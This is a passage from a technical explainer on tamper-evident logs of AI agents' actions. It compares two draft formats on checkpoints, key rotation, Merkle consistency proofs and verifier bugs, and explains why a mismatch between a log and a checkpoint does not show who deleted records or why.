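Toraman's draft lets each deployment decide how often the firm signs a checkpoint and how the checkpoint reaches the auditor. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a second draft from August 2026, has firmer rules. It makes publishing checkpoints optional, but a producer who publishes them must declare a maximum interval between them. The producer sends them to witnesses, parties other than the log's operator that keep the checkpoints and confirm that each extends the last. If the firm had promised a checkpoint every day and a witness had received none since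 3 June, the witness would know that something was missing without seeing the log. The draft also forbids the producer from claiming that records added after the last witnessed checkpoint have any more protection than an unwitnessed log gives them.

### New keys and stolen keys

Organisations replace signing keys routinely, and sometimes after a theft. In Toraman's format, an agent cannot change its key partway through a log, because the verifier rejects any log in which one agent's records carry two different key identifiers. This stops someone with another trusted key from adding records in the purchasing agent's name, but the firm has to start a new log whenever it replaces the agent's key.

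The hash chain does not connect the new log to the old one. Suppose the firm had replaced the key after record 7 and recorded the second purchase in a new log. It could then hand over just the old log and checkpoint A, which would match each other. The auditor would need some other way to learn that a second log existed.

Toraman's draft also has no mechanism for revoking a key, but the TypeScript verifier adds one. If its file of trusted keys marks a key as retired, the verifier rejects everything signed with that key, including checkpoints from when the key was in normal use. This rule makes sense because the signer chooses the date on a signature, so the date cannot prove that the signature was made before the key was stolen. But once the firm retires `buyer-1`, an auditor who uses the updated file can no longer rely on checkpoint B or the records it covers. An auditor who expects a dispute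 should probably verify the log while the key is still current and keep the result.

Mih's design lets a log keep its identity when the producer changes its signing key. Before signing a checkpoint with the new key, the producer adds a log entry, made under the old key, that names the new one. Each checkpoint also includes the previous checkpoint's size and cryptographic commitment, which links the history before the change to the history after it.

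Neither draft can stop a thief from signing with a stolen key. In Toraman's format, someone with the purchasing agent's key can cut the log at record 7 and sign a checkpoint that passes all four checks, and Toraman acknowledges that the draft cannot address this. In Mih's format, a thief can sign false future checkpoints and could presumably use the stolen key to announce a replacement key of their own. But Mih's rules require a witness to compare the previous size and commitment listed in each new checkpoint with those of the last checkpoint it accepted. If they differ, or if the new checkpoint does not extend the old one, the witness must refuse the new checkpoint and treat the failure as evidence that someone has altered the log.

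Toraman's checkpoints do not refer to earlier ones. A forged checkpoint for record 7 therefore looks normal by itself, but someone who had kept checkpoint B would notice that the log used to be longer. Mih recommends that witnesses keep every checkpoint they receive for a log, not only the latest, and an auditor using Toraman's format would be wise to do the same.

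## Comparing the presented log with the checkpoint

To compare a log with a usable checkpoint, the auditor's software finds the record with the checkpoint's sequence number and checks whether its hash matches the one in the checkpoint. The steps below follow the rules in Toraman's August draft.

### The steps

Suppose the presented log has passed its own checks and contains $n$ records, numbered 0 to $n-1$. The verifier has computed their hashes $h'_0, \dots, h'_{n-1}$ from the records themselves. The checkpoint, if there is a usable one, gives a sequence number $s$ and a head hash $H$.

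1. If there is no usable checkpoint, report the tail question as unanswered, say why, and stop.
2. If $s > n-1$, the log ends before the record that the checkpoint describes. Report a head conflict and stop.
3. If $h'_s \neq H$, record $s$ is not the one that the checkpoint describes. Report a head conflict and stop.
4. If $s = n-1$, report an exact match.
5. Otherwise, report a consistent extension and state that $n-1-s$ records follow the checkpoint.

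Toraman groups the results of steps 4 and 5 together as "consistent". It seems better to report them separately, because only an exact match covers every record in the log.

Step 3 compares only one pair of hashes, but because of the chain it covers every record up to $s$.

The verifier has to compute the hashes itself. In Toraman's format, each record also stores its own hash, in a field that the record's signature does not cover. If the verifier trusted that field, the firm could rewrite record 11, sign the new version and copy the old $h_{11}$ into the hash field, and the log would still appear to match checkpoint B exactly. Toraman therefore requires the verifier to recompute the hash and reject any record whose stored value differs.

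Counting records from zero can also cause mistakes. Toraman's checkpoints give the number of the last record, while Mih's give the number of entries, so the checkpoint for the complete purchasing log contains 11 in Toraman's format and 12 in Mih's. A program that read Mih's 12 as a record number would look for record 12 in the complete log, fail to find it and report a conflict.

### Five cases from the purchasing log

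Checkpoint A gives record 7 and $h_7$, and checkpoint B gives record 11 and $h_{11}$.

| Presented log | Checkpoint | What the comparison finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records 0 to 11 | B | Record 11 is the head and has hash $h_{11}$ | Exact match |
| Records 0 to 11 | A | Record 7 has hash $h_7$, and four records follow it | Consistent extension |
| Records 0 to 8 | B | The log has no record 11 | Head conflict |
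| Records 0 to 11, with record 7 rewritten | A | Record 7 does not have hash $h_7$ | Head conflict |
| Records 0 to 8 | None | Nothing to compare | Tail question unanswered |

Editing a record normally breaks the chain, but in the log with the rewritten record 7, someone with the signing key changed that record's order confirmation, corrected the links in records 8 to 11 and re-signed records 7 to 11. The new chain passes its own checks, but record 7's hash no longer matches the one in checkpoint A. Lowering the payment in record 6 would have the same effect, since record 7 holds record 6's hash. If the firm had rewritten only records 8 to 11, the log would still pass the comparison with A as a consistent extension.

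All five logs are valid by themselves, and in Toraman the tail result does not change that. Even after a head conflict, the verifier reports that the records passed their own checks. This is reasonable because every record in the log of records 0 to 8 is genuine. The draft defines no common format for a verifier's report, so each program can present the two results differently.

A head conflict establishes only that the log and the checkpoint disagree. A missing tail is one possible cause.

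### Why "unanswered" does not mean "no truncation"

Without a checkpoint, the auditor's software has nothing to compare the log with. If it reported "no truncation", the auditor would wrongly assume that it had checked. The report would also be false for the log of records 0 to 8, which is missing three records.

Giving a clean report when no checkpoint is presented would also give the firm a reason to withhold checkpoints. Records 0 to 8 conflict with checkpoint B, so the firm could get a clean report on the same nine records by not handing B over. If the report instead leaves open whether the tail is missing, the firm can still withhold B, but the client can see that nobody has checked the tail and can ask for a checkpoint.

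Toraman applies the same principle to other kinds of evidence. A verifier that received no acceptable evidence on some point must not report that no evidence exists.

The June version of the draft wrongly stated that the format detects tail truncation within a presented log. A developer who relied on that sentence would believe that a clean result means nobody deleted anything from the end. Toraman corrected it in August, but by then a separate draft, on records of engagements at physical sites, had adopted that part of the text by reference, including the mistake.

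An unusable checkpoint also leaves open whether the log's tail is missing. The verifier reports why it couldn't use the checkpoint, so the auditor knows what to ask for, such as an undamaged copy of the checkpoint file, a checkpoint for the right log, or a public key missing from the keyring.

### An older checkpoint and a longer log

The agent keeps working after the firm signs a checkpoint. If the firm signs one every night and the auditor asks for the log the next afternoon, the log will normally contain records that the checkpoint does not cover. An exact match is likely only if the agent has stopped or the firm signs a new checkpoint when it hands over the log. For a busy agent, a consistent extension is the usual result, and Toraman forbids verifiers from reporting it as a conflict.

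Suppose the client received checkpoint A in June, the firm later hands over all twelve records, and both the checkpoint and the log are genuine. A verifier that compares A with the log's current head will find different record numbers (7 and 11) and different hashes ($h_7$ and $h_{11}$), and may wrongly accuse the firm of tampering. Authenticating A does not prevent this error, because A is authentic. The verifier has to compare A with record 7 instead of the current head.

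"Older" here means the checkpoint covers fewer records. The verifier should judge this by sequence number, since Toraman's draft does not require the timestamps in a log to be in chronological order.

A consistent extension does not verify the records after the checkpoint. Records 0 to 8 also extend checkpoint A by one record, although the agent wrote three more. Step 5 therefore gives the number of records after the checkpoint. "Consistent up to record 7, with one later record not covered" is harder to misread than "tail check passed".

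An auditor who holds several checkpoints should compare the log with each of them. A log of records 0 to 8 extends A but conflicts with B, so an auditor who used only A would miss the problem. Comparing the log with A is worthwhile even if it matches B exactly. Since $h_{11}$ depends on record 7, a log that matches B should also match A. If it does not, the auditor has two signed checkpoints that cannot both describe the same history.

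### Comparing Merkle roots

The comparison described so far requires every record from the beginning of the log. Toraman's verifiers reject a log that starts anywhere else, so an auditor who already holds checkpoint A cannot check only the records from 8 onwards. This hardly matters for twelve records, but an agent that runs for years might write millions, and the firm may have good reasons not to show all of them to an outsider.

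With a Merkle tree, the verifier can check that the presented log extends the checkpointed one without holding the records. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, chose a tree for PunkGo, which logs what AI agents do on a person's own computer. Zhang points out that checking whether one hash chain is the beginning of another takes work proportional to the number of records, while with a tree the work grows only with the logarithm of that number.

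A checkpoint for a Merkle log contains the number of records and the root. An auditor who has all the records can compute the root of the first eight and compare it with the root in checkpoint A. Otherwise, the auditor needs a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that a larger tree extends a smaller one.

The usual rules for both the tree and the proof come from RFC 9162, the IETF's specification of Certificate Transparency version 2.0. Write $D[a:b]$ for records $a$ to $b-1$, $H$ for the hash function (no longer the checkpoint's head hash) and $M$ for the root of a list. A list with one record $d$ has the root

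$$M(\{d\}) = H(\texttt{0x00} \,\|\, d)$$

and a list of $n > 1$ records has the root

$$M(D[0:n]) = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, M(D[0:k]) \,\|\, M(D[k:n]))$$

where $k$ is the largest power of two smaller than $n$. The bytes `0x00` and `0x01` separate records from internal nodes. Without them, someone could take the two hashes inside a node, present them as a single record and get the same root for a different log.

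### The proof from eight records to twelve

Checkpoint A covers eight records, so its root is $R_8 = M(D[0:8])$. Checkpoint B covers twelve. The largest power of two smaller than 12 is 8, so the tree for B splits after the first eight records:

```
              R12
            /     \
          R8       X
         /  \     /  \
       0–3  4–7  8–9  10–11
```

In symbols,

$$R_{12} = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, R_8 \,\|\, X), \qquad X = M(D[8:12])$$

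The auditor has $R_8$ from checkpoint A and $R_{12}$ from checkpoint B, and lacks only $X$, which covers records 8 to 11.

The IETF's general procedure gives the same answer. To build a proof from size $m$ to size $n$, it splits the larger tree at $k$. If $m \leq k$, everything to the right of the split is new, so the procedure adds the hash of the right-hand part to the proof and continues with the left-hand part. Here $m$ and $k$ are both 8, so the left-hand part is the whole of the old tree. The auditor already knows its root, and the procedure has nothing to add:

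$$\mathrm{PROOF}(8, D[0:12]) = \{\} : M(D[8:12]) = [X]$$

The colon joins two lists, so the complete proof is one hash, or 32 bytes with SHA-256. To build $X$, the firm hashes records 8 to 11 as leaves $L_8$ to $L_{11}$ and combines them in pairs:

$$X = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, L_8 \,\|\, L_9) \,\|\, H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, L_{10} \,\|\, L_{11}))$$

It sends $X$ to the auditor, whose software computes $H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, R_8 \,\|\, X)$ and compares the result with $R_{12}$. If they are equal, the log at checkpoint B begins with the same eight records as the log at checkpoint A.

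The auditor does not have to trust the firm to supply the right value. Suppose the firm had changed record 6 before signing checkpoint B. The first eight records would then have a different root, $R'_8$, and B would contain $H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, R'_8 \,\|\, X)$. To pass the check, the firm would need some $X'$ for which

$$H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, R_8 \,\|\, X') = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, R'_8 \,\|\, X)$$

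These are two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows a practical way to find.

The possible results are much the same as for a hash chain. A log with the same size and root as the checkpoint is an exact match, and a larger log with a valid proof is a consistent extension. A smaller log, or one of the same size with a different root, is a head conflict. A failed proof is harder to interpret because the proof is unsigned and a damaged copy would also fail. The auditor should therefore ask for another copy of the proof, or for the records, before reporting a conflict.

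The proof reveals nothing about what the four new records contain. If the client wants to see one of them, say record 9, the firm can send it with an inclusion proof, which shows that the record is in the tree. This proof consists of three hashes: $L_8$, the hash covering records 10 and 11, and $R_8$. The auditor hashes record 9 and combines the result with each of these in turn, which should produce $R_{12}$. In Zhang's system, an inclusion proof for a log of 10,000 entries takes 448 bytes, the size of 14 hashes.

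### Proof length and Merkle Mountain Ranges

The proof from eight to twelve is unusually short because the eight old records form a complete subtree of the new tree. If the firm had signed a checkpoint after record 8, covering nine records, the proof from nine to twelve would contain four hashes:

$$[\,L_8,\; L_9,\; M(D[10:12]),\; R_8\,]$$

The auditor would combine $R_8$ and $L_8$ to rebuild the nine-record root, then use all four hashes to rebuild the twelve-record root. Both results have to match the signed checkpoints.

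A consistency proof for a log of $n$ records contains at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ hashes. The limit is 21 hashes for a million records and 31 for a billion. With SHA-256, 21 hashes take up 672 bytes. Doubling the log raises the limit by one hash.

Mih's Checkpointed Local Log uses a variant called a Merkle Mountain Range. It leaves the complete subtrees side by side instead of joining them under a single root. The top of each subtree is a peak, and the checkpoint commits to all the peaks. The sizes of the subtrees are the different powers of two that add up to the number of records:

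| Records in the log | Subtree sizes | Peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 11 | 8, 2, 1 | 3 |
| 12 | 8, 4 | 2 |

Under RFC 9162, the software computes the root of an eleven-record tree by joining record 10 with the pair of records 8 and 9. When record 11 arrives, the new tree can't use that hash, because record 10 is now paired with record 11. In a Mountain Range, record 10 stays by itself until record 11 arrives. New records add hashes but never rearrange the existing subtrees, which suits software that writes each record as the action happens.

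To prove an extension, the producer shows that every old peak is still a peak or now lies beneath a larger one. When the log grows from eight to twelve records, the peak over records 0 to 7 does not change. When it grows from eleven to twelve, that peak again stays the same, and the two smaller peaks end up under a new peak over records 8 to 11. The size of these proofs also grows with the logarithm of the log's length. Mih takes their exact format from a separate draft and requires a producer to give the proof to a witness with each checkpoint or on request.

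### Faults in five verifiers

Toraman's draft lists many ways in which the code of its five verifiers did not meet the draft's rules as of 14 August 2026. Several of these faults concern the comparison with a checkpoint.

None of the five verifiers could report a consistent extension, because they compared the checkpoint only with the log's current head. A log that had grown therefore produced the same failure as one that had lost its tail. An auditor who gave any of them the complete purchasing log and checkpoint A would have received a finding against an honest firm. The TypeScript verifier used one message for both cases, but it at least listed an extended tail as a possibility. The Go verifier returned only a status word, so its users could not tell the cases apart.

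Toraman found this fault by auditing the source code. All five treated an old checkpoint as evidence against the log, and they also falsely reported tampering when a checkpoint was unauthenticated.

When there was no checkpoint, four of the five verifiers reported the log as valid and did not mention the tail. Only the TypeScript verifier had a field, `tailChecked`, to show whether it had made the comparison. All five stopped at the first failure, so if a log contained records spliced in from elsewhere and had also lost its tail, the auditor would learn about only one problem.

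The rule that separates extensions from conflicts was new in the August draft. The June version treated a mismatch as truncation, and the verifiers did much the same.

### Why agreement did not expose the faults

All five verifiers agreed on the shared tests, which compared the TypeScript, Go, Rust and C# verifiers with the Python one. Toraman explains that such tests cannot detect a behaviour missing from the Python verifier. That verifier had no separate result for an extension, so the others could agree with it and still be wrong. If the test cases had included an extension, a Rust verifier that handled it correctly would have appeared faulty.

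A port copies the original's design choices, including checking only the current head. Agreement among ports shows that the translations are faithful, but not that the original follows the specification.

Toraman demonstrated this with five records of a critical wire transfer, each of which broke the draft's rules about record contents. In one, a simulated agent had supposedly executed the transfer outside any simulation, and another had a date in month 13. The five verifiers accepted all five records, giving 25 identical and incorrect results.

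An outside test in July 2026 did use independent software to examine the 23 adversarial files then in the collection. According to Toraman, it found an integrity problem in every one. This is good evidence that the files contain detectable faults, but the test would not have revealed the problem with extensions, because adversarial files test whether a verifier detects bad logs. A verifier that reports an extension as a failure raises a false alarm about a good log. Testing for that error requires a good log and an expected result taken from the specification rather than from another verifier.

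Anyone choosing a verifier can test for the same fault in a few minutes by giving the verifier a complete log and a genuine checkpoint from several records earlier. If it reports tampering or truncation, it has the fault.

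## Why a mismatch shows disagreement and not its cause

Suppose the auditor compares records 0 to 8 of the purchasing log with an authenticated copy of checkpoint B, which gives record 11 as the head, and gets a head conflict. The firm may have deleted three records to hide the second purchase, as the client will probably conclude, but the auditor could have received the same files for other reasons.

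### Five histories behind the same files

| Cause | What happened | Did the firm's log ever contain records 9 to 11? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The agent wrote twelve records and the firm signed B. Someone then deleted records 9 to 11. | Yes |
| Restored backup | The agent wrote twelve records and the firm signed B. A disk then failed, and the firm restored a backup made after record 8. | Yes |
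| Two versions | The firm kept two versions that shared records 0 to 8. It signed B for one with three more records, which it showed its insurer. It showed the auditor the other, which had nine records at the time and later gained a different record 9. | In one version |
| Test copy | After record 8, engineers copied the log and its signing key to a test server, where a test agent rehearsed a second purchase. The checkpoint software read the wrong server and signed B for the test copy. | No |
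| Wrong entry | The agent stopped after record 8. Someone filled in the checkpoint by hand and took the number and hash from an unsigned draft of a purchase that the firm had cancelled. | No |

The three extra records can have the same content in every row. B then contains the same hash $h_{11}$ each time, and the auditor receives the same bytes. Toraman lists similar explanations: a deleted tail, two divergent histories, a checkpoint made over a different log, and a signer's error.

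The argument against naming a cause has five steps:

1. The verifier's result depends only on its input, which consists of the records, the checkpoint and the trusted keys.
2. All five histories can produce the same input.
3. The result is therefore the same whichever of them took place.
4. No single cause in the table applies to all five histories.
5. If the result names one of these causes, it is false in the other histories, and the verifier has no way to tell which history it is dealing with.

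In all five histories, the verifier can safely report that an authenticated checkpoint gives record 11 as the head and that the presented log doesn't contain that record. If the client asks whether someone deleted the tail, a suitable answer is `INDETERMINATE`, which Toraman's draft provides for evidence that does not settle a question.

The second step depends on what the files contain, and some errors can be identified from them. If the signer had entered the number 11 next to $h_8$, the auditor would see that the hash belongs to record 8. No other record should have that hash, so the checkpoint would have to be wrong. B contains $h_{11}$, which matches none of the nine records, so the auditor can't use this method to tell whether the checkpoint is wrong.

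### Whether a lower number means deletion

The client might object that three records must be missing, because B covers twelve and the firm handed over nine.

This assumes that B accurately describes the log the firm handed over. If B came from a test copy or a wrong entry, the firm's log never had more than nine records. Even if it once had twelve, the firm may still hold the other three but not have handed them over, for example because an export script stopped early.

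Certificate Transparency logs have produced similar conflicts by accident. Their operators publish checkpoints, called signed tree heads (STHs), and outside monitors check them against each other. Ayer reported in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (28 February 2017) that a log run by the security company Venafi had signed one tree head for 90,161 certificates and another for 90,167, with no valid consistency proof between them.

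Steve Topletz of Venafi then posted a timeline. At 18:42, the log had signed a head for 90,167 certificates. Amazon's storage service was failing that day, so the most recent backup dated from 17:36. An automatic recovery loaded that backup, and at 22:23 the log published a head for only 90,161 certificates. Anyone comparing the two heads would have seen the log shrink by six entries. Venafi stopped the server two minutes later and had published a correct head again by 22:32.

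A log run by TrustAsia appeared to shrink much further. Ayer (2020), in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs*, reported a bad head for 228,935 certificates. Kurt Roeckx, who also collected tree heads, found that the log had signed a head for 454,600 certificates about a third of a second later. Someone looking only at the sizes might have thought that half the log had vanished and come back. TrustAsia traced the problem to a stress test for which its engineers had cloned the production system. One of the test machines was connected to the production cluster by mistake, so the log signed a head for the cloned data while the real log was still growing.

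Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists 23 failures, four of which involved inconsistent heads. Operators' mistakes caused all four: one operator reused a key for a test log, Venafi botched its recovery, and TrustAsia's misdirected test server affected two logs.

These cases show that accidents are a realistic explanation, but they are weak evidence of how common accidents are among agent logs. The operator of a certificate log usually has little to gain from removing a certificate, whereas a firm arguing with a client about an overpayment has an obvious motive to delete entries, so deletion may well be more likely in the firm's log. An auditor can reasonably take that into account, but the suspicion comes from knowing about the dispute. Comparing the log with the signed checkpoint doesn't help the auditor distinguish deletion from a restored backup.

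A complete copy of a log that only grows cannot conflict with an accurate checkpoint of the same log. The client can therefore fairly demand an explanation from the firm, even before anyone knows what caused the mismatch.

### Evidence that narrows the causes

Suppose a former employee of the firm sends the auditor records 9 to 11. Record 9 holds the hash of record 8, the other links are intact, the signatures are valid, and record 11 has the hash $h_{11}$. The auditor then knows that B describes a continuation of the presented log and that someone used the agent's key to sign three records that the firm did not hand over. A wrong entry copied from an unsigned draft becomes an unlikely explanation for the mismatch, though someone could have signed the draft afterwards without changing its hash, because Toraman's record hash does not cover the signature value.

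The other four histories remain possible. A bank statement showing the second payment would make a rehearsal on a test server very unlikely. It would not show who removed the records from the firm's copy, or whether they did so on purpose.

If the log uses a Merkle tree, a consistency proof can provide some of the same evidence without the records. The auditor computes the root for the nine presented records, and a valid proof from size 9 to size 12 shows that B commits to those nine followed by three that the firm did not present. This rules out a mistyped root or a checkpoint of an unrelated log, but none of the five histories in the table, because in all of them the extra records follow record 8. The proof also doesn't show what the three records contain or whether anyone signed them, since a leaf can be the hash of any bytes.

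The auditor can compute two of the proof's four hashes from the presented records, but someone else must provide the hash of record 9 and the hash covering records 10 and 11. If the firm says a disk failure destroyed everything after record 8 and then produces these hashes, some information about the missing records must have survived, and the auditor should ask where it was stored.

A second, different record 9, also linked to record 8 and signed with the agent's key, would be strong evidence that two versions exist. Toraman distinguishes this from two byte-identical copies of a record, which may only mean that someone sent it twice. If the two records differ, Toraman concludes that the issuer signed two histories at one position and calls this the serious case.

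Two different signed versions of record 9 can arise by accident. If the firm restored a backup made after record 8 and the agent resumed work, it would write a new record 9. A cloned agent running alongside the original, or a thief with the signing key, could also produce a second version. To establish equivocation, the auditor would also have to show that the firm gave the two versions to different parties.

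Storage and backup logs give the most direct evidence of whether records were deleted or a backup was restored. They may show a disk failure followed by a recovery job, or a delete command from a particular account. But the operator usually keeps these logs too. Topletz's timeline came from Venafi's own systems, and Ryan Sleevi, who worked on Chrome's certificate policy, noted that a dishonest log operator could have accepted another certificate during the confusion and then omitted it. Outsiders would not know unless that certificate turned up. Ben Laurie of Google replied that this is true of any log at any time.

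An honest operator's logs may not reveal the cause either. *Elephant2026h1 index corruption and repair* (Stradling, 2026) describes a corrupted index in a certificate log run by Sectigo. The company thought an earlier outage was the likely cause, but the first sign of corruption appeared about six days after it. The access logs showed no requests for the affected entries in that time, so Sectigo could not use them to tell when the damage began. The index showed signs of corruption again after Sectigo rebuilt it.

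Records from an outside storage provider would be harder for the firm to alter. A firm could also document each recovery when it happens. *Continuity Receipts* (Nikolaichuk, 2026) proposes registering a signed statement about it with a transparency service. If the firm had registered one in July, the client could not easily dismiss the backup story as an excuse invented in September. But the statement would still be the firm's own account, and a firm can restore an old backup deliberately. Similarly, a delete command identifies an account but not the person using it, and might have come from a routine cleanup script.

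Some log software makes accidents less likely. According to *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API*, an operator can restore old storage, run parallel copies or reuse keys without causing a consistency failure. The software relies on a compare-and-swap store, which replaces a saved value only if it still matches the expected one. If an agent log used a similar safeguard, a head conflict would be harder to explain as an accident, though the firm might still have tampered with the store.

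### Two drafts, two ways to report a conflict

Toraman's draft forbids a verifier from naming a cause it "did not observe". The August revision calls a mismatch `checkpoint-head-conflict` because interpreting it as truncation, as before, meant accusing someone of something the comparison had not established.

Mih sets a stricter rule. If a witness refuses a checkpoint because it does not follow on from the last one accepted, the witness must treat the failure as evidence of "log mutation", never as an error to retry.

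The witness knows more than the auditor in the opening example because it received the earlier checkpoint itself, so nobody can withhold or later replace it. Mih acknowledges that a verifier with no record of earlier checkpoints cannot detect a producer who keeps two histories that are each consistent on their own. If a witness holds two checkpoints that are actually incompatible, someone used the producer's key to sign both. *tlog checkpoint*, a specification for transparency logs, forbids a log from signing a checkpoint inconsistent with any it signed before, but a log can break that rule through accident or fraud.

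A mismatch justifies refusing the checkpoint, but it does not prove that anyone changed the stored log or show which checkpoint is wrong. A witness that had accepted Venafi's correct head at 18:42 would have refused the shorter, incorrect head at 22:23. Both versions of the log apparently extended an earlier head for 90,155 certificates. A witness that had last accepted that earlier head could have accepted the incorrect one at 22:23 and then refused the correct one at 22:32.

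Mih's rule is also too broad, because the previous size stated in a checkpoint can differ from the one the witness has stored even when nothing is wrong with the log. Suppose the witness accepts a checkpoint for eight records, a network fault blocks the next one, for ten records, and the producer then sends one for twelve. The last checkpoint gives ten as the previous size, but the witness has stored eight. Under Mih's rule, this mismatch is evidence of log mutation, although the log has only grown. The obvious remedy is to deliver the missing checkpoint and resubmit the last one, but that is a retry.

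*tlog witness*, another transparency log specification, separates a missed checkpoint from a failed proof. If the log operator starts from the wrong size, the witness returns a "409 Conflict" error with the size it last signed, so the operator can send a proof from there. If the consistency proof fails, the witness returns a 422 error. This seems the better design, because a retry cannot get an incompatible history past a witness that still has the old checkpoint and checks every proof. Mih's rule does prevent software from quietly retrying until everyone has forgotten the first failure, but a witness could prevent this too by permanently recording every failure.

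A failed proof is more suspicious than a missed delivery, although the proof itself may be damaged. Once the witness has ruled out damage, it can say that the producer's key signed two incompatible histories. The firm may have deleted records or restored an old backup, and "log mutation" is a fair description of either. But the term is wrong if the firm signed a checkpoint for a test copy and the real log never changed.

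Strict consequences don't require settling the cause. In the Venafi discussion, Ayer argued that browsers should stop trusting any log that signs inconsistent heads, even by accident, because monitoring software would otherwise keep raising alarms. Laurie disagreed, provided that Venafi could show that every certificate was still in the log. Chrome retired the affected TrustAsia logs after accepting that the cause was a mistake. The client's contract could likewise require the firm to produce the missing records or bear the disputed cost whenever a head conflict remains unexplained.

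### Wording for an incident report

Ayer's first message about Venafi is a good model for an incident report. It identified the two heads, stated that the log could not provide a valid consistency proof between them, and did not guess why. For the purchasing log, the auditor could defensibly write:

Checkpoint B, signed with key `buyer-1`, gives record 11 as the head of `purchasing-17`, but the log the firm presented on 14 September ends at record 8. We have not established why they differ.

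On the same evidence, the auditor could not defend this sentence:

> The firm deleted records 9 to 11 to conceal the second purchase.

To support the claim that the firm deleted three records to hide a purchase, the auditor would need evidence that the records belonged to the firm's log, that they described a real purchase, that someone acting for the firm deleted them, and that this person meant to hide the purchase.

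## How a withheld tail escapes the comparison

If a log is missing only its newest records, a checkpoint produces a head conflict only if it covers at least one of them. When the service firm cuts records 9 to 11 from the purchasing log, checkpoint B exposes the cut, but checkpoint A doesn't because it covers none of those records. The shortened log therefore passes if B doesn't reach the auditor, either because the firm withheld it or because nobody had signed it yet.

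### Three cases without a conflict

| What the auditor receives | What happened to checkpoint B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Records 0 to 8 and no checkpoint | The firm withheld it, along with A | Tail question unanswered |
| Records 0 to 8 and checkpoint A | The firm withheld it | Consistent extension, one record not covered |
| Records 0 to 8 and checkpoint A | The firm deleted records 9 to 11 before B was due and never signed it | Consistent extension, one record not covered |

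Without a checkpoint, the auditor at least knows that nobody has checked the tail. Farley (2026) points out in *Acta Signed Receipts*, a format for signed records of access decisions, that the newest record is usually the one an operator would least like a reviewer to see. Keeping the checkpoint in the same folder as the records does not protect the tail, because whoever deletes the records can delete the checkpoint too.

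The result with checkpoint A looks reassuring because an honest log that has grown since its last checkpoint gives the same result. The firm could get an even better result by withholding more. If it hands over only records 0 to 7, they match A exactly, and all four records of the second purchase are missing. An exact match means that the checkpoint covers every record the firm presented, but the firm may have written more.

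If the firm never signed B, it can truthfully tell an auditor who asks that A is the latest checkpoint. The auditor cannot tell from its files whether the firm never signed B or is hiding it.

### When the presenter chooses both the log and the checkpoint

Suppose the firm holds a log of $n$ records and several checkpoints, whose heads are records $s_1 < s_2 < \dots < s_k$. It can choose any shorter length $m$, hand over records 0 to $m-1$, and withhold every checkpoint with $s_j \geq m$. The head of each remaining checkpoint is in the shortened log with the right hash, so every comparison gives an exact match or a consistent extension.

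The argument about shortened chains still applies when the presenter chooses which checkpoints to add, because an honest firm whose agent had stopped after record $m-1$ would hold the same records and checkpoints. Toraman accepts that if the presenter withholds both the tail and the checkpoint that would show it is missing, nothing in the presented records reveals the omission.

*Traceable World State* (2026), which describes a replayable log for robots, extends the point to replacing the whole log. An attacker who can replace the log and every outside checkpoint can calculate a new, internally consistent chain. The paper lists a trusted final digest, a digital signature, a remote timestamp and an independently kept checkpoint as possible defences. The signature is the weakest of these against the firm, because the firm has the key.

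The argument fails once the auditor obtains one genuine checkpoint with $s \geq m$ that the firm did not select. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) relies on this when it recommends anchoring Merkle roots at known entry counts, so that a verifier notices a tree with too few leaves. This protects entries only up to the last anchored count.

### How many records can be uncovered

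Even when an outside party receives every checkpoint, the newest records are uncovered for a while. The number depends on three quantities:

- $r$, the rate at which the agent writes records
- $D$, the maximum interval between checkpoints
- $L$, the delay between signing a checkpoint and an outside party holding it

Suppose the firm signs one checkpoint at noon and the next at noon plus $D$. The second one arrives at noon plus $D + L$. Until then, the outside party's latest checkpoint describes the log as it was at noon, so just before the arrival about

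$$r(D + L)$$

records are uncovered. At 200 records an hour, with a checkpoint every 15 minutes and a delay of one minute, this comes to

$$200 \times \frac{15 + 1}{60} \approx 53$$

The second purchase took four records, so 53 records could hold thirteen purchases like it. Just after a checkpoint arrives, only about three records, those from the last minute, are uncovered. The average number of uncovered records over time is $r(D/2 + L)$, or about 28.

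Mih finds the same window, the checkpoint interval plus the delay at the witness, for a different attack, in which a producer writes a record late and backdates it. The producer can withhold or backdate a record until an outside party holds a checkpoint that fixes the record's place.

The peak rate is a safer choice for $r$ than the average, because an agent that averages 200 records an hour may write most of them in bursts, and a burst at 1,000 an hour would leave about 267 uncovered. If the software collects records and adds them to the log later, that lag is a further delay to add to $D$ and $L$. Mih lets a producer declare a maximum lag and recommends adding each entry as the action happens, because a producer who assembles the log at the end of a period can choose which entries to include, and no later check can detect that.

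The limit of fifty-three also applies only at any one moment, so the total over the life of the log can be higher. A firm that controls the key could drop inconvenient records shortly before every checkpoint, re-sign the rest and carry on. In practice, the firm has a period of $D + L$ to decide whether to keep each record.

### What a shorter interval costs

With the rate and delay unchanged, the interval has these effects:

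| Interval between checkpoints | Checkpoints a day | Most records uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 | 4,803 |
| 1 hour | 24 | 203 |
| 15 minutes | 96 | 53 |
| 1 minute | 1,440 | 7 |

Once checkpoints are less than about a minute apart, the firm would gain more from faster delivery than from more frequent checkpoints. Even a checkpoint after every record would leave roughly three records uncovered because of the delivery delay.

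A checkpoint in Toraman's format takes about 320 bytes, so storing one a minute uses less than half a megabyte a day. The work for outsiders is a bigger obstacle than storage, since each recipient has to check and keep every checkpoint. Mih doubts that a producer with thousands of records a day could bear the expense and delay of registering each record with a central service, and the example agent writes 4,800 records a day.

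Frequent checkpoints also reveal more about the business. Each of Mih's checkpoints gives the size of the log, so someone who receives one a minute can see when the agent was working and how active it was. Mih suggests padding the log with reserved entries but doesn't specify how to do this. Frequent checkpoints also cause more false alarms. At one-minute intervals, a five-minute network fault produces five missing checkpoints, and people soon learn to ignore such warnings.

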